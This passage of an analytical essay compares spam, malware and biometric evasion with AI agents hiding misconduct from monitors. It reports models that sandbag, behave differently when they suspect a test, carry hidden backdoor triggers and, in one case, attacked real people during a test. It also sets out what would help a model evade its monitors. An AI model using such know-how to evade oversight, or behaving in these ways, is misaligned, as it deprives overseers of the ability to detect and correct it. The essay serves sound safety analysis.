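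Finding those disguises took far more effort than applying them. The median number of queries needed ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst case took almost 6.5 million. These counts exclude the attempts that failed at the start, which were 16% on one filter and 28% on the other. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expect that someone who knows the field could use far fewer queries. Even so, a low minimal cost does not imply a low fixed cost.

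The number of queries an evader can make also depends on what happens after a failure. A spammer can open another test account. If a website suspends a customer's account after one blocked session, each account allows very few tests, though an operator with many accounts could still collect answers.

### Early attempts to fool the filters

While researchers developed these models, filter makers argued about whether spammers could defeat statistical filters by adding innocent words, a tactic known as Bayesian poisoning. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, and those with Bayesian filters denied it.

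In 2004, Graham-Cumming ran two tests on POPFile, a Bayesian filter. In one, he added random words to spam without feedback about which messages got through, and only 0.04% of the altered messages reached the inbox. The other test used feedback and succeeded, but only after he had sent 10,000 messages to a single user, so in the formula F was very large and n was one mailbox. The feedback came from remote images in the emails, so a mail program that did not load them would have defeated the method.

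Other researchers had mixed results. According to Graham-Cumming's review, one team found that random words defeated the filter SpamBayes but not CRM-114, although critics objected that the test emails lacked most of the header information that real filters use. Another team added common words to the spam used in training, which reduced the share of flagged emails that were actually spam from 84% to 67% in one test. An evader can therefore harm a filter's users by causing false alarms, even if no extra spam gets through.

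In a further experiment, Graham-Cumming sent a filter 341,700 extra messages to corrupt its statistics. This got 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, so each one took almost 3,400 extra messages. He concluded that such poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable".

Personal filters made it especially hard to reuse a disguise. In the post *spammers have found work around?*, SpamBayes developer Peters (2004) explains that a spammer can buy a filter shared by many large organisations, find a message that gets past it and send it to millions of people before the vendor responds. A disguise developed against one person's trained filter may be useless against anyone else's, because each person's mail produces different weights. Peters therefore thought spammers gained much more from attacking shared systems.

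But sharing a filter also makes defence cheaper, because a large provider can spread the cost of building it over all its users, just as a spammer spreads the cost of a disguise over all its targets. Reiley and Rao (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, find that these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers. A spammer who gets past a filter on one person's computer learns little that works against other people's filters, but the owner has to supply all the training examples.

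The experiments in *Good Word Attacks* suggest how much retraining could help. Disguising spam reduced the amount that two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, only 1% as many as in the original training data. They gave extra weight to these messages, which included disguised spam. The retrained filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more disguised spam than the original filters had blocked before the spam was disguised.

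This is strong evidence that a defender with labelled examples can recover from a known disguise. It is weaker evidence about whether the defender can keep up with a spammer who keeps adapting, because the spam used for retraining and for testing drew its extra words from the same list. If a spammer switched to a new list, the defender would have to start again. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding new words. They also had labels for all the disguised messages, which a real defender may lack.

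### Whether spammers won

Spammers sent about 100 billion emails a day, but email providers screened out the overwhelming majority before they reached even a junk folder, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). The programmer Paul Graham had already declared that filters were winning, reporting in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, despite messages designed to get past it. That was one technically skilled person's mail, but large providers later achieved comparable results against at least one major source of spam.

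For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, then counted the visitors. They also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 7 in every 100,000 messages from its pharmacy campaign reached their Gmail inboxes, and none reached their Hotmail inboxes. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 130 in every 100,000.

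Over 26 days, Storm tried to send almost 350 million of the altered pharmacy emails. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the website, and 28 tried to buy something. Their orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 for every million emails. Sending spam typically cost just under $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money if its owners had hired someone else to send the emails. After allowing for the pharmacy's share of the revenue, Kanich and colleagues calculated that sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to make a profit.

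Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suspect that its operators were advertising on their own behalf, which would have made each additional email almost free. The researchers estimated that the whole campaign brought in around $7,000 a day, but they saw only about 1.5% of the network and based the estimate on just 28 attempted purchases. They warn against applying their figures to other campaigns.

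Given these numbers, spam could survive even if good filters stopped nearly all of it. When another million emails cost almost nothing, a spammer can profit from a tiny fraction of recipients. Many of those recipients may have been poorly protected, since Kanich and colleagues found many smaller email domains that appeared to have no effective defence. So the persistence of spam is weak evidence that spammers could beat the best filters.

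The defenders' success was expensive. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. According to the two economists, quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012), the costs included people's time, important messages lost in junk folders, prevention services, and servers with more than five times the capacity that legitimate mail would have needed.

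That ratio of 100 to 1 shows that defenders can keep recall high and still spend far more than their opponents earn. On the evidence up to 2012, spammers did not defeat the best filters, but everyone else had to pay for those filters. The ratio does not compare the cost of evasion with the cost of retraining, because much of the $20 billion came from the volume of spam, and people would have borne some of it even if no spammer had ever disguised a message. The figures also predate language models that can write a different message for every recipient, so they cannot show how well filters perform now.

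### What limited spam besides filtering its content

Defenders could also identify spam by the computer that sent it, instead of by its words. A blacklist records the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam, so that mail servers can refuse further messages from them. Kanich and colleagues checked almost 41,000 of Storm's computers against one blacklist and found that 81% had been on it at some point. Most were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions to send spam. Half of those added later appeared within an hour and a half. At most email domains, a smaller share of a computer's messages got through after it was listed.

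Changing the wording of a spam message does not improve the reputation of the computer that sends it, so spammers had to find new computers. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes how blacklists and the closure of badly secured mail servers pushed spammers towards more sophisticated delivery methods, including networks of hijacked machines. Reputation checks therefore raised the cost of sending spam but did not end it. Operators of hijacked networks spread their fixed costs by renting the networks to other spammers.

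Sender authentication addresses a different weakness, that the original email system lets anyone put any address in the "from" line. Standards such as SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a receiving server check whether a domain's owner authorised a message sent from it. A spammer can pass this check by registering a new domain, so authentication cannot identify spam by itself. But it makes a bank or an employer harder to impersonate, and it gives reputation systems a more reliable identity to track.

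Removing a major sender could reduce spam more than any improvement in reading messages could. Conversable Economist recounts that worldwide email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer went offline in 2009.

Spammers also had to get paid. Levchenko and colleagues collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, traced the businesses behind them and made more than 100 purchases. They found that a few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, imitation luxury goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer could change a message in seconds and buy a new web domain cheaply, but the shops behind the advertisements needed a bank willing to process card payments.

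Visa and Mastercard could fine or expel the banks involved. Levchenko and colleagues found little public evidence of how often they did so, and concluded that any pressure they applied in 2010 was not enough to stop the trade. Blocking payments also helps only against conduct that requires a payment. An agent that copies a website's public pages, unlike one that books a flight, may never make a payment that anyone could block.

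## What malware and biometric detectors teach, and where the comparison fails

Spammers can mangle much of an advertisement and still sell something, but people who write malware (harmful software) have less freedom because a program they alter must still run. Even so, they made the oldest detection method of little use against new programs, so antivirus companies began watching what programs do. Websites and AI developers now watch agents in a similar way, so the history of malware gives some idea of how long behavioural signatures last. Systems that recognise people by their typing or mouse movements offer further evidence, because forgers have tried to imitate these behaviours.

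### Why antivirus programs turned to behaviour

An antivirus signature, unlike a behavioural one, is usually a sequence of bytes copied from a known piece of malware. It has to be long enough that harmless programs are unlikely to contain it. The antivirus program searches each file for the sequences in its database, which is fast and causes few false alarms. But *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (2014), a survey, notes that a slight mismatch lets a file escape and that scanning takes more computing resources as the database grows.

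Malware writers therefore looked for ways to change the bytes while keeping the function, as *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (2019) recounts. Some encrypted most of the program, leaving only the decryption code for a signature to match. When they began to vary that code too, antivirus companies ran suspicious files on a simulated computer until the files decrypted themselves, then searched for the usual signatures. Metamorphic malware rewrites its code each time it copies itself. A signature needs sixteen distinctive bytes, according to *Metamorphism* (2026), and the copies may share fewer than that.

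By 2013 this kind of variation no longer took much skill. In a guide published that year, the American standards agency NIST warned that unskilled attackers could buy or download toolkits that produced customised malware. Attackers could send a different program to every victim, so NIST thought it unsurprising that products based largely on signatures could not keep up. The toolkit's maker had already done the work of disguising the malware, and users could produce each new version with almost no effort.

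Later figures suggest that the practice became common. Verizon's 2016 report on data breaches found that 99% of malware hashes appeared for 58 seconds or less. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Microsoft (2017) reported that about 96% of the malware files blocked by its antivirus program, Windows Defender, appeared only once, on a single computer.

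Microsoft also described how quickly a large security provider can respond. In April 2017 a customer downloaded a new version of Spora, a family of malware that extorts money from its victims (ransomware). The file was new to Defender, which flagged it as suspicious, blocked it from running and queried Microsoft's servers. A classifier there put the chance that the file was malicious above 95%, and the servers generated a signature. Eight seconds after the first query, Defender had quarantined the file, and Microsoft could block it for every other customer too. But if 96% of malware files turn up on only one computer, a new signature will rarely help anyone else. Most of the benefit came from the classifier, which recognised a malicious file that nobody had labelled.

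Behavioural detection does not need an exact match. The defender runs a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, or watches it on the user's computer, and looks for suspicious conduct. *Mapping the Internet* (2021) argues that malicious behaviour is hard to conceal because it is what defines malware. It also helps the defender that the attacker needs the program to keep working. In Lowd and Meek's terms, any change that breaks the program or prevents the harm has an infinite cost, so the attacker has to choose among versions that still work and cause the harm. An enormous number of different byte sequences can encrypt a victim's files, for example, but all of them have to alter the files.

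Observed behaviour can still be ambiguous. A program that uploads documents to a cloud folder, for example, may be stealing them or backing them up. Monitoring behaviour made evasion harder, but Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that attackers could still evade behaviour-based detectors by making an intrusion resemble normal activity.

Much like malware, an agent's actions have to work. An airline's website has to accept the booking, and the computer has to be able to execute the command. Written reasoning is less constrained, because a model may still benefit from reasoning that a reader would find unclear, whereas a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Experience with malware is therefore a better guide to monitors that check actions than to monitors that read reasoning.

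### The Pyramid of Pain

Security teams often use a diagram by the analyst David Bianco to describe how hard evasion is. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014) ranks the kinds of evidence that can reveal an attacker by how hard they are for the attacker to change. According to the security company SOCRadar, Bianco introduced the pyramid in a 2013 blog post and added its lowest level the following year. The right-hand column below lists what may be the nearest equivalents for AI agents, which are not part of his scheme.

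| Level, from the top | What a change requires of the attacker | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Retraining, probably the hardest change of all | The model's habits in planning and carrying out a task |
| Tools | A new tool, with time to test it and learn it | The harness and the browser-automation software |
| Network and host artefacts | Removing traces that useful activity tends to leave | Traces of that software in requests and page events |
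| Domain names | Registration and usually a fee | The online services that the agent connects to |
| Internet addresses | Very little | The address of the computer that runs the agent |
| Hash values | Almost nothing, and they can change by accident | An exact record of one earlier session |

The pyramid is a practitioner's judgement, and Bianco's slides give no measurements of how much each level burdens attackers. It has still been influential. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that a MITRE research centre built on it, and repeats its central claim that detecting attackers at a higher level burdens them more. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, explains that the pyramid also ranks evidence by how hard it is for defenders to collect and use, with the hardest at the top. Defenders can easily load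 a list of bad hashes into their software, but recognising an attacker's methods takes much more work.

Bianco illustrates the "tools" level with a team that had faced the same attack tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how the tool communicated over the network, because a separate component handled that. Eventually the team noticed that a distinctive function belonged to the underlying part, which had never changed, and from then on they could detect the tool reliably. The signature that Choudhary and colleagues traced to browser-automation software was durable for a similar reason.

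Many of the cues that websites use therefore seem to belong around the middle of the pyramid. But Bianco had in mind a single attacker or team that chooses the tools, finds the servers and does the work. With an agent, the model, the harness maker and the operator may each control only some of those choices, so the same cue can be easy for one of them to change and impossible for another.

At the top level, one of Bianco's examples is an attacker who habitually packs stolen data into an encrypted archive before moving it. Data can be stolen without this step, but the archive is a durable cue because people find it hard to abandon methods they have practised for years. Bianco says that continual retraining could become so burdensome that attackers "question their commitment".

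An operator can change an AI agent's instructions in a minute, and a developer can retrain the model and update every copy. If models reliably followed instructions, agents could easily change habits that people find hard to change. But in Wang and colleagues' forum task, some agents kept pasting text despite being told to type it. The task tested an ordinary instruction in a few products, so it is weak evidence of what a determined operator could achieve.

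The pyramid does not cover actions that the harm requires, such as deleting an audit log, because changing habits cannot remove them.

### Malware that behaves well during analysis

Once defenders began running suspicious programs in sandboxes, malware authors had a reason to detect sandboxes. Much modern malware checks for signs of analysis and causes damage only when it reaches a real victim. If it finds such signs, it may crash, stall or imitate harmless software. Security researchers call this kind of check a red pill and an attempt to hide the sandbox a blue pill, after the film *The Matrix*.

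*Evasive Intelligence*, which four security researchers published in March 2026 and revised in November, applies this experience to AI agents. Their comparison is about testing, and they "do not claim that agents are malware". If an adaptive system can observe the conditions of a test, those conditions become part of its input, and it may behave well in the test and differently elsewhere. Training, instructions or a badly designed reward could all produce this pattern, even if the system has no stable goal of its own.

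The researchers think an agent could plausibly learn to tell tests from real use when three conditions hold: it works over many steps, it can use its tools to examine its environment, and it benefits from appearing safe because of how people select or deploy it. Coding agents work over many steps and can read files, check the time and inspect running programs. It is harder to establish whether they are under pressure to appear safe, because that depends on how each developer trains its models and chooses which to release.

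*Evasive Intelligence* says that AI safety studies demonstrate pieces of the risk "only preliminarily and under controlled conditions". In one of those studies, researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt. The behaviour stayed hidden during ordinary testing and survived standard safety training. But the researchers built in the trigger, much as a malware author writes a check for a sandbox, so the experiment shows that conditional misbehaviour is possible but not how likely a model is to develop it without being deliberately trained to. Other work that the paper cites found models deliberately underperforming on some tests of their abilities, again in controlled settings.

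The argument also moves from passing tests before release to avoiding monitors afterwards. Malware has done both, but the two tasks require different things of an agent. To pass a test, an agent that recognises it only has to behave well until it ends. To evade a monitor, the agent has to continue the misconduct while making it look like something else, which requires some idea of what the monitor detects and enough control to change it. The studies that *Evasive Intelligence* cites mostly examine whether agents recognise tests and how they behave in them. These studies are good reason to distrust a clean test result, but much weaker evidence that an agent could disguise its conduct from a monitor with little effort.

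The paper recommends that developers test an agent in several versions of its harness and report the worst result. It also suggests running "shadow executions", in which the agent uses realistic systems but its irreversible actions have no effect, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after release. These measures make a test harder to distinguish from real work. Something similar has already happened with malware, as virtual machines have become so common that detecting one no longer reliably indicates an analyst.

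Another recommendation is to treat probing as a warning sign, for example when an agent repeatedly checks system properties or timings. A model that probed its monitor would then risk exposing itself, which would make the initial work of finding a disguise harder. But a coding agent may check the same things to find out why a program is slow. A developer would need to know how often honest agents do this before setting a tolerable false-alarm rate, and *Evasive Intelligence* provides no measurements of it.

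### Bodily traits and habits

Biometric systems identify people, or confirm that a person is present, by bodily traits, such as fingerprints, or by habits, such as typing rhythm. Faking a trait usually means deceiving a physical sensor, but software can imitate a habit if it can produce the same sequence of actions with the same timing.

*A-Live* (2026) relies on a physical trait, the tiny movements produced by a person's nerves and muscles. Ordinary motion sensors can pick up these movements, which engineers often discard as noise. The researchers built a motorised platform to generate artificial movements and concluded that the real ones reliably distinguish live people from machines. An AI agent has no muscles, so it cannot produce this signal itself. But a website would receive only data from a device, and would need a way to check that the data was genuine. *A-Live* does not provide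 a secure way to send the result from a phone to another platform, and leaves that to future work.

Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, tested whether timing alone could expose malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands into a computer. They paired 18,816 recorded sessions of human typing with artificial sessions that contained the same text but had timings from twelve generators. Their detectors received only the time each key stayed down and the gap before the next one.

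Detectors separated people from machines almost perfectly when tested on the same generator they were trained on, but they often did much worse on other generators. They transferred well between generators that worked in similar ways, which suggests that a defender needs examples of each broad type of imitation but not of every program. More elaborate imitation was not reliably harder to detect.

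Lotto and colleagues then trained a detector on a mixture of four generators. Its AUROC was above 0.9 against nine of the twelve, 0.887 against another, and about 0.71 against the remaining two, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of those two was in the training mixture, and the same type of detector had scored above 0.9 against it when trained on it alone. Adding variety to the training data had therefore made the detector worse at catching a generator it was trained on. The researchers attribute such losses to spreading a fixed number of examples over too many types.

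This affects whether a defender can recover easily by retraining. Lowd and Meek's spam filters regained nearly all their lost performance with a small number of new examples, but they faced only one kind of disguise at a time. A defender that has to cover many kinds at once may need more examples of each, or several detectors. The typing study does not show how much of a burden this would be in practice, because it ran entirely offline, with no physical devices, and did not measure how many real users the detectors would interrupt. It also assumed that the attacker did not know the detector's settings.

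Studies of mouse movement have had similarly good results against known imitations. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) used data that included real movements from 58 people, and reported an average accuracy of 93% in detecting realistic artificial movements from a single trajectory. *How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) reported that detection was perfect for artificial movements and caught most recordings of human movement that bots had replayed from a different website. It concluded that no single technique was enough, because the best defence depended on the type of imitation.

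Much biometric research tests whether the person at the keyboard is a particular user. An impostor then has to match that user's habits, and Lotto and colleagues note that an impostor with access to the user's own timing data is more dangerous. A website looking for agents usually checks only whether the visitor is a person. That gives the evader an easier target, since resembling any person is enough. But the detector can also look for signs of automation that no human visitor would produce.

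Some detectors built to tell humans from bots fail against agents that make no attempt at disguise. Choudhary and colleagues tested four detectors that could label a session only as human or bot. Three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of ordinary agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent, but the researchers consider the features it relied on coincidental and its success brittle. The errors disappeared when they added "agent" as a third label, which required examples of agents but no new kind of measurement.

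The perfect score may be partly due to the people and agents doing different tasks. The people solved CAPTCHAs, whereas the agents filled in forms, read articles and used menus. The bot sessions were simulated, but the researchers point out that this does not affect the comparison between real agents and real people.

### How an agent differs from a human evader

Malware authors and spammers can study a defence for years. So can the operators who disguise agents on websites, and much of this history applies to them directly. It applies less well to a model that its own developer is monitoring, because the model may lack several advantages that human evaders have.

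One is the chance to see the detector's results. Malware authors have used commercial services to see them before sending a program to any victim. CyberScoop (2025) reports that an international police operation in May 2025 shut down one such service, AVCheck, where criminals could test their programs against a range of antivirus products. Dutch police considered it one of the most widely used services of its kind, according to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

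An operator whose agent gets blocked by a website also learns the verdict, though a website that quietly counts or slows its visitors reveals less. Whether a monitored model learns the verdict depends on what the monitor does. The model can detect that a command failed because the monitor blocked it, but may get no sign of an alert sent to a human reviewer. Silent alerts help the developer keep the monitor's verdicts hidden, but they let the action go ahead, so a developer that wants to prevent harm often has to reveal some information about its monitor.

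The model also has to remember what it learned. A malware author can review last month's failures, but a model normally starts a new session with no record of earlier ones unless the harness stores notes or the operator supplies them. If a model happens on a way of acting that its monitor overlooks, it cannot reuse the discovery without remembering it, so a single use has to justify the initial effort of finding a disguise. This favours the developer, though less so if agents kept long-term notes that other agents could read, and *Evasive Intelligence* warns that agents might learn to recognise oversight through accumulated experience.

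Training can also provide the missing memory. If a developer rewards a model for completing tasks without being flagged, the model can try many variations, the reward reflects the monitor's verdict on each, and training preserves whatever succeeded. The model would then have a malware author's main advantages without deciding to seek them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, although other training pressures could still favour conduct that merely looks safe.

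Most human evaders can easily keep trying, including spammers and web agent operators who can readily open new accounts. Repeated attempts are riskier for a model under its developer's monitoring, because each attempt at misconduct leaves a record and one detected attempt may lead to an investigation. When many copies of a model run millions of sessions, the monitor may miss some harmful actions by chance. But these chance failures don't give the model a dependable way to evade the monitor unless something carries the successful behaviour into later sessions.

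Copies of an agent in the same harness also run the same model through the same software, so they share habits far more closely than people do. Two criminals who use the same toolkit may still plan and type differently. A defender who learns to recognise one copy has a good chance of recognising the rest, and a developer can use one confirmed case of misconduct to learn what to look for in millions of other sessions. This is probably the defender's greatest natural advantage on websites, where most agents are unmodified products. But once somebody finds a disguise that works, every copy can use it, which raises the number of uses in the cost formula and lowers the cost of each one.

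The biggest difference is what happens after detection. Closing AVCheck took a service away from malware authors but not their skills. A developer that catches its own model misbehaving can take away its tools, return to an earlier version, retrain it or withdraw it. Antivirus companies have never had that power over malware authors. Being able to withdraw the model gives the developer a strong advantage, provided it has detected the problem and is willing to lose a valuable product.

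Retraining is less certain to help, because it may remove only the form of misconduct that the monitor detected. *Evasive Intelligence* predicts that better monitoring could push agents from obvious violations towards actions that are easier to explain away. To check whether retraining had removed the misconduct itself, the developer would need a test that does not rely on the same cues as the monitor.

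A website can block other people's agents or complain to the company that runs them, but it can't retrain or withdraw the agents itself. A company that values its reputation may respond to a complaint. But nobody can recall a model that operators have already downloaded to their own computers, and an operator who loses access to one commercial agent can often switch to another.

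## Whether a model knows what is watched and can change it

A model monitored by its own developer has fewer ways to hide than an operator who disguises agents on a website. Its chances of hiding depend on the second premise, that the agent can know the cues, and on the part of the third that concerns the model itself, that it can change those cues without giving up its task.

Arguments about this often run together four things that need separate evidence.

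| What the model would have to do | What would demonstrate it |
|---|---|
| Suspect that someone is observing it | It raises the possibility more often when observed than when not |
| Know which cues the monitor uses | It names them more accurately than a guess would |
| Change a cue when told to | The cue changes and the model still completes its task |
| Change a cue unprompted | The cue changes with no instruction, while the misconduct continues |

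For example, a model can know about a cue that it cannot change, or be able to change one and never do so.

### Suspecting a test

AISI tests frontier models before their developers release them. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

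The 96% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. Suppose that a model raised the possibility in 96% of tests and in half of its real sessions, and that one session in 100 was a test. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would suspect 96 of the 100 tests and 4,950 of the 9,900 real sessions, so only about 2% of its suspicions would be right. The figure of one half is invented, and the true share could be far lower. A model may also consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is.

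Anthropic uses a stricter measure. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means that awareness affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these numbers from the model's system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

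The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of which way the choices changed or by how much. Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might conclude that nobody can be harmed and become less careful.

Something like the careless reaction occurred in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task AISI had set it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports simulated replications of that test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem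 was most prominent in Mythos 5. A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can therefore be both strong and badly founded, and an agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones can't reliably confine its misconduct to unobserved sessions.

OpenAI has the same concern about its own tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is whether test results hold outside the test. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), explains that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away. OpenAI had already acknowledged in March, in work with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that this awareness had influenced alignment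 test results.

All of this evidence concerns tests, which differ from monitoring in daily use. An agent at work hardly needs to guess whether it is monitored, because developers openly describe their monitoring. But suspecting that it is monitored gives the agent little help in deciding what to change.

### Knowing what the monitor looks for

An experiment at OpenAI separated a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its knowledge of what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They compared the models' success rates in these safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which surprised the researchers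 because the usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming an objective changed success rates substantially, and the correct objective moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

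This is fairly strong evidence that, in these tests, knowing the test's purpose mattered more than suspecting a test, and that models often got the purpose wrong. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested on persistence, when the test is really about respecting warnings, may push past the warning and fail. But a test's objective is much broader than a cue, so an agent could know that a test was about warnings without knowing whether the grader read its commands, its reasoning or both.

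Much of the research on detectors is public, as is Anthropic's description of its coding monitor's rules, so an agent with a browser can look them up. That doesn't show that any model knows the cues when it acts. The agent would have to recall or find the document, recognise that the monitor it faces works the same way, and allow for changes since publication. It also couldn't learn from a list of the 50 features in one study how much weight another website's detector gives each one after training on its own visitors.

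Knowing a cue doesn't help an agent if the cue is part of the misconduct, as with a command that disables logs. A monitor that is a language model may not have a fixed list of cues, because it judges the whole transcript. An agent might be able to anticipate the judgement of a monitor built on a similar model, but Hsu and Arnesen did not test that.

Cam (2026) argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers should consider filtering details of particular training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms out of the pretraining data for potentially dangerous models. Cam draws on Apollo Research's report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoned spontaneously about how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training, and on Anthropic's system card, which describes Mythos 5.2 reasoning in detail about how a particular training method reinforces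 different behaviours.

Both observations show that models can reason about how training works in general, but not that they know what a particular monitor measures. Cam acknowledges that the case for filtering relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and colleagues at the research group Geodesic are now running experiments on it. If filtering proved effective and took few resources, it would weaken the second premise for models. Filtering would do less against an agent that can search the web, and nothing against human operators, who can read the research.

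Hsu and Arnesen's work comes closest to testing whether models can name the cues a monitor uses. The models in the study often misidentified even the general purpose of the test.

### Changing written reasoning on instruction

A model controls its written reasoning more directly than any other cue a monitor might use, because it produces every word.

In March 2026 the evidence suggested that models had very little control even over the words in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from five existing benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science and programming, and adding an instruction about the reasoning to each one. The model might have to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, use only lower-case letters, or add a given word to every sentence.

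The researchers defined controllability as the share of attempts in which the reasoning followed the instruction. Across 13 models, it ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the low scores.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. One small open model lost more than 90% of its score during that training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their control slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised control on the instructions used in the search, but most of the gain disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

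OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It admitted that it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low as models improved, and it promised to publish the measurement for new models as an early warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the measurement in a section on monitoring under adversarial conditions, separately from monitoring under ordinary conditions.

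By December AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. They still had great difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. AISI says the finding applies only to tests with an explicit instruction, and it gives no data on how common such behaviour is in real use. AISI and OpenAI set different tasks, so their results cannot be compared directly, and the size of the change since March is uncertain.

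The difficulty with long texts is important because a single lapse may be enough to alert a monitor. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of letting the forbidden content slip into any given thousand words, and that lapses are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *k* thousand words without a lapse is then 0.98ᵏ:

- 98% for 1,000 words
- about 55% for 30,000 words
- about 0.2% for ten sessions of 30,000 words each

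The 2% is invented, and real lapses are probably not independent, since a model that has lost track of an instruction may keep breaking it. A monitor may also overlook a single lapse. But the calculation shows how a model that nearly always complies in a short answer can still fail over a long task.

A model's reasoning can also become less revealing if the model solves the problem without writing any reasoning down. In AISI's tests with mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student an estimated 40 minutes. The best result among the models AISI had tested previously was on problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

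On that scale the ability grew almost sevenfold. It also matters for the first premise, because the more a model can work out without writing, the less its actions depend on its written reasoning. But a competition problem is self-contained, whereas an agent that sabotages a program has to respond to what its tools return over many steps. We therefore can't infer from the 40 minutes how long a plan a model could carry out without writing anything down.

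The change in Astra had drawn comment by September, when *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) described a debate over whether anyone could monitor the model while it worked. Safety researchers thought that it did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race into "unmonitorability". He had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommended public reporting and said developers should consider how their decisions affect how well monitors can use written reasoning. Constantin reports that the European Union's code of practice turns the recommended public reporting into a filing with the EU's AI Office.

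AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported a significant decline in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

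Training may be part of the reason. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, but in one small model trained on mathematics. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training, so a developer cannot count on further training to keep control low.

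The March scores also leave out half of the third premise, because they measure only whether the reasoning followed the instruction. A model that avoided every forbidden word but got the answer wrong would still count as a success.

### Changing behaviour without being told

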